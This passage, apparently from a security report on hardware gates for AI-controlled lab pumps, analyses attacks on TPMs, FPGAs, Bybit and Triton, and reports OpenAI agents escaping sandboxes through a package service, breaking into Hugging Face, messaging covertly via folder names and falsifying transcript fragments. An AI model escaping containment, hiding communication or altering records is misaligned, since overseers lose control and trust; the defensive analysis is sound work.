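A PCR is useful as a record only if it returns to zero when the machine restarts and at no other time. In the earlier toy example, measurements of 12 for the firmware and 45 for the kernel left the register at 29. If an attacker can clear the register while their own software is running, they can send it 12 and 45 again and get 29. The TPM will then sign a quote that matches the approved software and unlock any key tied to that register value.

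### The Cisco trust anchor

The closest precedent for an attack on an FPGA gate is a flaw in Cisco network equipment. In 2013 Cisco introduced the Trust Anchor module, which is meant to stop a router, switch or firewall from running altered software. In many products, the module is an FPGA. Kataria, Housley and colleagues write in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* that FPGAs appeal to manufacturers that want the same protection across very different machines without depending on an outside supplier.

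The researchers, from the company Red Balloon Security, studied a router called the ASR 1001-X. It starts up as follows:

1. The FPGA loads its configuration from a memory chip.
2. It checks the router's first two start-up programs and supplies the first of them to the main processor.
3. The main processor runs these programs, which check and start the operating system, a version of Linux.
4. If the FPGA found that the second start-up program had been altered, it resets the processor after about 100 seconds.

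The FPGA is therefore separate from the processor and can stop it, as a gate must. But the router's Linux system included a utility for updating the FPGA's configuration. Neither the utility nor the driver beneath it checked where a new configuration came from, and the FPGA had no way to authenticate one. Anyone with full administrator rights on Linux could rewrite the component that was supposed to protect the router from altered software.

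Kataria and colleagues didn't need to understand how Cisco's circuit worked to stop the FPGA from resetting the processor. An FPGA of this family has tens of thousands of logic blocks but only a few hundred pins, and it can affect the rest of the router only through those pins. The researchers changed 15 bytes of the configuration, along with the checksums that detect accidental damage. The FPGA could still detect altered software but could do nothing about it. The change survived restarts and blocked further updates to the configuration, so an attacker could keep Cisco's repair from being installed.

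### How an attacker would get that far

In its security advisory, Cisco (2019) stresses that an attacker needs administrator rights, access to the underlying operating system and an exploit written for the specific router model. These requirements make an attack harder, but the trust anchor was meant to protect the router from someone who had already met the first two. Access to the operating system was also not especially rare. Kataria and colleagues list seven other vulnerabilities, disclosed in 2018 and 2019, that might have provided it.

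The researchers also found a flaw themselves in the router's web interface that let a remote user who could log in run commands with full rights on Linux. Combined with the FPGA flaw, it let an attacker disable the trust anchor over a network. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019), from the team that handles computer security for the European Union's institutions, also states that the combination might allow a remote attack.

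Cisco's list of affected products covers routers, switches, firewalls and voice-call equipment. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one router, and Cisco considers an exploit for one model unlikely to work on another. Tenable's *Thrangrycat* (the researchers' nickname for the flaw) reports that Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor itself. Cisco's advisory attributes the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages updates to an FPGA in its Secure Boot hardware. The distinction matters little to anyone building a gate, because unsafe update code can defeat a sound circuit.

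Cisco developed software fixes and offered no workaround for customers who couldn't install them. Most of the fixes reprogram a hardware component on site, and if this fails, the device may need replacing. When Cisco last updated the advisory, in November 2019, it knew of no malicious use of the vulnerability.

Kataria and colleagues think more flaws may appear, because the ASR 1001-X still depends on an FPGA that cannot authenticate its own configuration. They think a proper fix needs different hardware. Routers like this can stay in service for ten or twenty years, so many owners will have only the software fix for years.

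### The same attack on a pump gate

The processor in Cisco's router runs unless the FPGA interrupts it, so disabling one signal removed the protection. El-Hadedy's pump gate would have an advantage over this design because it carries the commands itself. If an attacker disabled its output pins, the pump would stop.

But the attacker could load a whole new configuration that passes every command to the pump, and all of the gate's guarantees would fail at once. They would need to know which pins lead to the pump and what commands it accepts, but they could ignore El-Hadedy's circuit.

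The researchers call the router's 100-second delay a design flaw because altered software can run until the reset. A pump set to 30 mL per minute would deliver 50 mL in that time. El-Hadedy's gate avoids this by holding back the entire job until its checks are finished.

Kataria and colleagues recommend a root of trust that nobody can alter and continuous checks of all trusted components while the device runs. They also recommend filling the FPGA's unused space, so that an attacker has less room for extra circuits, and not relying on an FPGA pin to reset the processor. For the laboratory, the most useful protection would be a signature check on new configurations that the main operating system cannot bypass. A check inside the update utility wouldn't be enough, because an attacker with full rights can write to the memory chip without it, as the researchers did. Owl Cyber Defense's filter,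 which accepts only signed configurations from a separate processor, is much closer to what the pump needs.

### Listening to the TPM's wires

Other attacks require physical access to the machine. A separate TPM chip communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard that the chip's tamper protection doesn't cover. Winter and Dietrich, cited by Jacob and colleagues, intercepted this traffic with fairly inexpensive equipment. They could also alter it to bypass the TPM's protections, including its record of the software that the machine loaded.

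The best-known target is disk encryption. In BitLocker's default setup, the TPM releases the disk's key to the processor once the PCRs match, so a thief who intercepts the traffic between them at that moment can read everything on the disk. A pump-signing key is safer because it never leaves the TPM, so an eavesdropper would see only requests and signatures. But an attacker who can alter the traffic could send measurements of the approved agent program to the TPM while the computer runs a different program. This would defeat quotes and any key that depends on PCR values.

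Manufacturers can reduce this risk in new machines by encrypting the link. ThisDay's *HP Launches New Hardcore Security Layers* describes HP's version, TPM Guard, which also ties the TPM to one computer so that a thief can't move the chip to another. The article repeats HP's claims without independent test results. It also says software updates can't fix the underlying problem, which lies in how the components communicate at start-up. On existing machines, Microsoft recommends that BitLocker users add a PIN. This helps when a person is there to type it, but an agent running unattended would need a program to supply it.

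### Copying everything inside a firmware TPM

A firmware TPM is on the same chip as the processor, so there are no exposed wires between them. Its security depends on the protected environment it runs in, which on AMD processors is a small built-in processor called the AMD Secure Processor. Jacob and colleagues attacked it with two to three hours of physical access and equipment that cost less than $200.

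Jacob and colleagues briefly dropped the voltage at a precise moment, which made the secure processor accept their code as AMD's. They used that code to obtain the chip's unique secret, which protects the TPM's stored data. With the secret, they could decrypt the TPM's permanent memory and the keys it protected. PCR conditions and passwords didn't stop them, because the TPM's program enforces those checks and they no longer needed the program. An attacker who has the secret can later read any new data just by copying the memory chip that holds it.

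For the pump, this would be worse than a stolen signing key. The attacker could also sign without the authority's approval, since nothing enforces that rule on a copied key. If the same TPM held the key that signs the machine's quotes, the attacker could also forge genuine-looking quotes for any software.

Jacob and colleagues confirmed the attack on three systems with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The voltage drop disrupts a check in code built permanently into the chip, which a firmware update can't rewrite. The older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors have a bug in the same permanent code that lets an attacker take control without a voltage fault, and AMD cannot fix it in chips already sold. The researchers didn't build the full attack for those generations, which store TPM data in a different format, but they consider them even more vulnerable.

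A secret that isn't in the TPM can limit the damage. If BitLocker also requires a PIN, the safety of its data after the TPM is broken depends on how hard the PIN is to guess. Similarly, the pump could check a second signature, made directly by the authority, so that a copied TPM key could not approve a dose by itself.

### Encrypted configurations and encrypted memory

Some FPGAs load an encrypted configuration to stop outsiders from reading or changing it. Starbleed, an attack published in 2020, does both on Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs. The flaw is in the silicon, so owners can only restrict access to the configuration port or replace the chip.

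The Zynq-7020 that El-Hadedy used has programmable logic from the same generation, but it normally loads its configuration through its built-in processor, so the result may not carry over directly. This doesn't matter on the test board, because software could load a new configuration there without breaking any encryption. A laboratory that relied on encryption to protect its gate would need the manufacturer to confirm whether the result applies to its exact chip. Reading El-Hadedy's configuration wouldn't reveal the key used to approve jobs, because start-up software loads that key separately.

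TEEs encrypt memory to protect it from someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory chips. In 2025, three research projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, attacked this protection with small devices inserted into that connection. The server processors they targeted always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and they have no counter to detect when old data has been substituted for new. TrustGuard's Sentry keeps a tree of counters to detect this, although doing so reduces speed.

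WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report stating that a machine is running the approved gateway even if it isn't. TRACE records and attested approvals for the pump both depend on those reports. If a verifier accepts any genuine key from the manufacturer, a key taken by opening one machine can also be used to forge reports about others. The laboratory can limit this by accepting only its own computers' keys, and it controls who enters its server room. On a rented server, it has to trust the cloud company's staff, which is what many customers use a TEE to avoid.

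### Attacks that need no one at the machine

An AI system confined to software could in principle carry out the timing attack, send a malformed command to a TPM, forge PCR values after a change of power state, or rewrite an unprotected FPGA. Most of these require control of the operating system, but the timing attack worked for an ordinary user and over a network. A misled model that can only choose from a short list of pump commands could do none of them, because it cannot run its own programs.

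Tapping the TPM's wires, dropping the processor's voltage and inserting a device beside the memory all need a person to do them. An AI system could try to trick someone into helping or pay them to help, so a locked room protects the gate only if the people with keys are careful.

Each of these studies shows that an attack works on particular products for someone with particular access, but none measured how often such attacks happen. Researchers also choose targets that look promising and tend to publish their successes, so Moghimi and colleagues' results don't show that half of all TPM makers have leaking chips. Cisco's statement that it knew of no malicious use is weak evidence that none occurred, because an altered trust anchor can hide the changes made to it.

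An attacker has to visit each machine to exploit the flaws that need physical access, though these flaws are often permanent. Most of the software flaws have patches, but an attacker who finds a new flaw can use it on every reachable machine of the same model. A new flaw like Cisco's is therefore a more serious threat than a voltage fault to a laboratory that keeps its equipment behind a locked door. For such a laboratory, keeping the FPGA's configuration out of the operating system's reach is a better use of money than buying a more tamper-resistant chip.

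## What deployed systems and incidents show

Researchers have broken TPMs and FPGAs in laboratories, on targets they chose. Incidents test other factors, such as how people configure a gate, what they approve and which routes bypass it. A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange and an attack on a refinery both involved hardware gates, but the attackers did not open the hardware or extract a key from it in either case. In a third incident, AI agents escaped an isolated test environment.

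Case reports are a biased sample. When a gate blocks a bad instruction, it rarely makes news, and the owner has little reason to publish it, so nobody can calculate from these reports how often gates succeed. Many reports also come from companies with an interest in who gets blamed. But one well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory.

### Bybit: three valid signatures

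On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea. The ether was in a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, and the wallet was a program on the blockchain that would act only on signatures from several people. Bybit's signers kept their keys in hardware wallets made by Ledger and prepared transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

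In the terms of the pump laboratory, the web page was the agent program, each Ledger device was a TPM with a signing key, and the wallet program was a pump that rejects unsigned instructions. The attack went as follows:

1. On 4 February, the attackers compromised the laptop of a Safe developer and obtained a session token for the cloud service that Safe used, according to Safe's preliminary findings in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.
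2. On 19 February, they replaced a file of the web page's code. Investigators quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) put this at 15:29 UTC.
3. The altered page worked normally until Bybit was about to make a transaction, as NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains.
4. At 14:13 UTC on 21 February, Bybit's signers started what looked like a routine transfer. The page showed them that transfer but sent different data to their Ledger devices.
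5. Three people signed. The transaction they had really signed replaced the wallet's program with one that the attackers controlled. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* puts the theft at 14:16, less than three minutes after the transaction began.

The evidence for this sequence is fairly good. On the day of the theft, Bybit said the attack had "masked the signing interface" (Kitco News, *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers*, 2025). Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, later found the altered code stored in the signers' browsers and no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's systems (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). Safe's account agrees, even though it places the break-in at Safe itself. Some gaps remain because the attackers deleted their malware and the command history from the developer's laptop.

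The hardware wallets protected the keys, but the attackers needed only one set of signatures, because the signed transaction changed the rules for all later transactions. An FPGA gate has a similar weakness if it accepts a new configuration through the same channel and with the same approval as an ordinary dose.

Requiring three signatures added less protection than it appeared to, because all three signers relied on the same web page and a deception that fooled one was likely to fool the others. If each signer had independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing a false transaction, all three would have missed it only once in a thousand times. Similarly, if a laboratory requires two scientists to approve a dose, the second approval adds little when both read the request on the same compromised computer.

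### What a signer has to see

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK, he said he had not checked the transaction data on his Ledger device before signing. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the loss partly to signers who approved without verifying the full details on the device.

Checking might not have helped much. The data for a change to a wallet's program consists largely of addresses and encoded values, which few people can interpret. Approving data in this form is called blind signing. Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security* reports that Ledger had removed blind signing in June 2024, after an earlier attack cost its users about $600,000. If so, either Ledger's change didn't cover this transaction, or the devices displayed something readable and the signers didn't read it.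 A clearer display could help in the first case but not in the second.

A signing device therefore has to generate the text on its screen from the same bytes that it signs. If the computer sends the description and the data separately, an attacker can change the data without changing the description. For the pump, the authority's device could receive the digits 0050, display "5.0 mL" and sign those digits. This is easy because the format is simple. A device that signs arbitrary programs would have to display a short summary of what each program will do, which is often impossible.

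When the device can't produce a readable description, it could display a hash, and the signer could compare it with one computed on a second computer. This would expose substituted data only if the second computer got the intended transaction from an independent source. Two computers that load the same altered web page would produce matching hashes.

A fixed rule could have stopped the theft without relying on anyone's attention. If the hardware wallets had allowed only transfers to approved addresses, as in Bhattarai and Vu's short list of typed actions, they would not have signed a change to the wallet's program. The exchange would have needed a separate key and procedure for that change. For the pump, doses and changes to the gate should require different keys, so that a person who thinks they are approving 5 mL cannot approve a new volume limit.

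### Triton: a key in the wrong position

Petrochemical plants often have two control systems. One runs the process, and the other, called a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. The safety system is an unusually close industrial analogue of a hardware gate because it is separate from the ordinary controls and can override them.

In August 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton or Trisis to try to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery, which were Schneider Electric Triconex models. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

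Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor disagrees with the other two, the controller removes it from service. This protects the plant from a random fault in one processor, but not from an attacker who gives all three the same bad program.

A physical key switch on the front of the controller was supposed to prevent that. The controller rejects program changes when the switch is set to "run" and accepts them when it is set to "program". *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the switch was set to "program" while the plant was operating. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* quotes the manufacturer's list of what an attacker needed: access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it, and a controller set to "program". An attacker could achieve the first two through software,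 but the third required someone at the plant to turn the key.

Jeffries and colleagues describe another weakness besides the switch, a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware that gave the malware full privileges. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product. The later account is more convincing because it draws on five more years of analysis and, in particular, because Dragos did not have all the malware's files. The firmware flaw also suggests that turning the key back afterwards might not have been enough. If firmware reads the switch and enforces its setting, altered firmware can bypass the switch. A switch for the pump's gate should break the electrical connection that carries new configurations into the FPGA.

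The attack failed because the controller's code did not pass a check, and the controller safely shut down the process. The plant's usual support provider did not recognise the first failures as an attack. The company called in security specialists only after repeated shutdowns, and they found the intruders. If the malware had passed the check, the plant might have run for months with a broken safety system, and the attack might have gone unreported.

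Public accounts don't explain why the key was in the program position. Jeffries and colleagues blame poor security practices, including a failure to separate the safety network from the rest. The networks were probably connected partly for convenience. Dragos explains that many plants connect the two systems because operators want the safety sensors' readings and shared wiring is cheaper. If the safety system is isolated, engineers have to walk to a particular workstation to change its program.

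Schneider Electric afterwards advised removing the key and locking it away when nobody is configuring the controller, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Jeffries and colleagues add that an alarm should sound when a controller enters program mode. Both measures depend on people. The laboratory could also wire the switch so that the pump has no power while the gate accepts new configurations. A forgotten key would then stop the experiment, and somebody would notice within minutes. A plant that has to change its safety program without stopping production couldn't use this arrangement.

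Attackers can also exploit an automatic shutdown. Dragos considered a needless shutdown the easiest effect to cause with this kind of access, because it requires much less knowledge of the plant than causing an explosion. A shutdown costs a refinery money, but a gate on an insulin pump has no equally safe response to a failed check.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protections such as pressure relief valves, which work regardless of what the controllers do. A small syringe is a cheap equivalent for the pump. If the flask holds 60 mL and the syringe holds 50 mL, one full syringe cannot overflow an empty flask, even if an attacker controls the computer, the gate and the authority.

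### Hugging Face: out through the package service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. During the tests, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The failure was in the boundary around a shared service. Agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store that could fetch packages from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to make it send requests to the internet. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the package service. Anderson's reference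 monitor must check every route, and OpenAI's controls did not meet that requirement.

At Hugging Face, the agents used login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, together with flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The credentials were genuine, so an identity check alone would have accepted them.

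The package service also let agents communicate when they should have been isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents wrote messages as folder names, which required only the permissions for installing packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack. As with the formula leaked through dose sizes, the sender encoded the message in its choice of permitted requests.

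Part of the cause was a faulty test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A gate designer should therefore expect an agent to look for another route when it cannot complete a task as intended, even if nobody has planted an instruction in what it reads.

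OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

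Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's own account. Still, their report is the only outside examination of the transcripts among these sources, and it agrees with OpenAI's account of the package service and the message board.

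The two accounts seem to differ on whether agents altered records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate record. The safer conclusion for gate designers is that the agent's own machine should not write the log, and TRACE's gateway already works this way.

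### Which gates the agents would have met

A hardware gate would have helped only if the agents' route passed through it. The effects in this table are inferences from the two reports, because nobody has repeated the incident with such hardware in place.

| Hardware measure | Was it on the agents' route? | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A one-way link that lets packages in and nothing out | Yes, if it replaced the package service's own connection | Agents could not have reached Hugging Face but could still have exchanged messages inside |
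| A hardware keystore for the package service's administrator key | Yes, for part of the attack | Agents could have used the key while they controlled the service but not copied it |
| Hugging Face accounts tied to hardware-held keys | Yes, at Hugging Face | Credentials found in public would have been useless, but the flaws in its systems would have remained |
| A TPM key that signs only with an authority's approval | No | The agents' requests did not need that signature |
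| Attestation of the sandbox | Only at the start | The sandbox would have passed, because agents attacked it after it had loaded |
| An FPGA gate on the accelerators that run the model | No | The gate would have approved the arithmetic as usual |

The one-way link is the strongest candidate, and the incident also shows why a physical link might do better than a software setting. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and created new connections that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. An agent with those rights can rewrite a firewall's rules, but it can't send data backwards through a data diode, because the hardware carries light in only one direction.

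Such a link would greatly limit research of this kind. Agents behind it can't request packages, so a person has to choose them in advance, and OpenAI notes that some of its work needed web browsing. Cloud customers also usually can't rewire their provider's network. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. Its longer-term plan relies on stricter network rules, two separate layers of network isolation and more monitoring.

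The keystore would have helped after the first break-in. Agents in an earlier run had copied the key that signs the service's administrator passes and left it where others could find it. Agents in a separate evaluation later used it to make themselves administrators. If the key had been in hardware, the second group would have had to take over the service themselves.

OpenAI also reports that a software check from its commercial products, in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company calls these experiments preliminary. It ran the check on old transcripts, so the agents could not adapt to the reviewer, and these agents had already worked hard to deceive an automated scorer.

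### Approval with a hardware key

Companies have begun to sell systems in which a person approves an agent's riskiest actions with a hardware key. In 2026, IBM described one that it built with Auth0, which makes login software, and Yubico, which makes a small security key called the YubiKey. It works in four steps:

1. An IBM agent proposes an action, such as a payment.
2. A policy engine decides whether the action is routine. If so, it goes ahead.
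3. If not, Auth0's software sends a request to the responsible person by a separate channel, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
4. For the highest-risk actions, the person approves by touching their YubiKey, which produces a signature.

Requiring a person to touch a key improves on a code or a phone notification, because a hijacked agent cannot touch the key and a thief cannot persuade someone to read out a signature as they might a code. IBM makes the stronger claim that the touch clearly proves a specific person authorized the action. A Yubico product manager, in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, calls the touch verifiable evidence of human intent, because the signature is mathematically tied to one approval request. Neither company gives measurements in these articles, such as how many bad requests people refused.

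The Bybit theft shows that a valid hardware signature doesn't prove the signer intended the transaction. The right people used the right devices, and their signatures were tied to one exact transaction, but they didn't intend that transaction. A YubiKey gives a signer less information than a Ledger device because it has no screen. The person reads the request on a computer or phone and then touches the key. If an attacker controls the software that writes the request, the screen could show a payment to Vendor X while the key signs an approval for a payment to someone else. The separate channel helps if the attacker controls only the agent, but not if the attacker controls the system that fills in the request's details.

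The policy engine is just as important because it decides when to ask for approval. If it requires approval only above $100,000, a misled agent could send $500,000 as ten payments of $50,000 without anyone touching a key. As with the pump, a running total would prevent this. The payment system also has to refuse any large transfer without a valid signature.

### How carefully people check

All these designs send some decisions to a person, as Sambrook and Sovio's keystore does when it has no committed hash. The incidents suggest how people can handle such decisions. Bybit's signers approved a transaction worth more than a billion dollars without checking it on the device. Support staff at the refinery initially treated an attack as a fault. OpenAI's responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let the evaluation continue. All of these people were trained, and the stakes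 were high in at least the first two cases.

Three failures don't give a failure rate, because nobody reported how many bad requests people in similar roles caught. They also don't measure approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. OpenAI's responders may have misjudged the danger, and Bybit's signers may have trusted the web page from the first day they used it.

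Approval fatigue is a reasonable worry. If a scientist receives 50 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious request will arrive about once every 200 working days. On the other days, approving everything without reading it produces the same results as careful checking and takes less time.

A laboratory could measure this by planting false requests, such as one for 500 mL, and counting how many the scientist approves. The system would discard the planted requests afterwards. To conclude with 95% confidence that the scientist misses fewer than one in twenty, the laboratory would need 59 planted requests in a row without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At one per working day, that takes about three months. The result would apply only to false requests that resemble the planted ones, since 500 mL is easier to spot than a plausible 8 mL. The test also would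 not detect errors caused by a false display, such as a screen that showed 5 mL while the device signed 50 mL.
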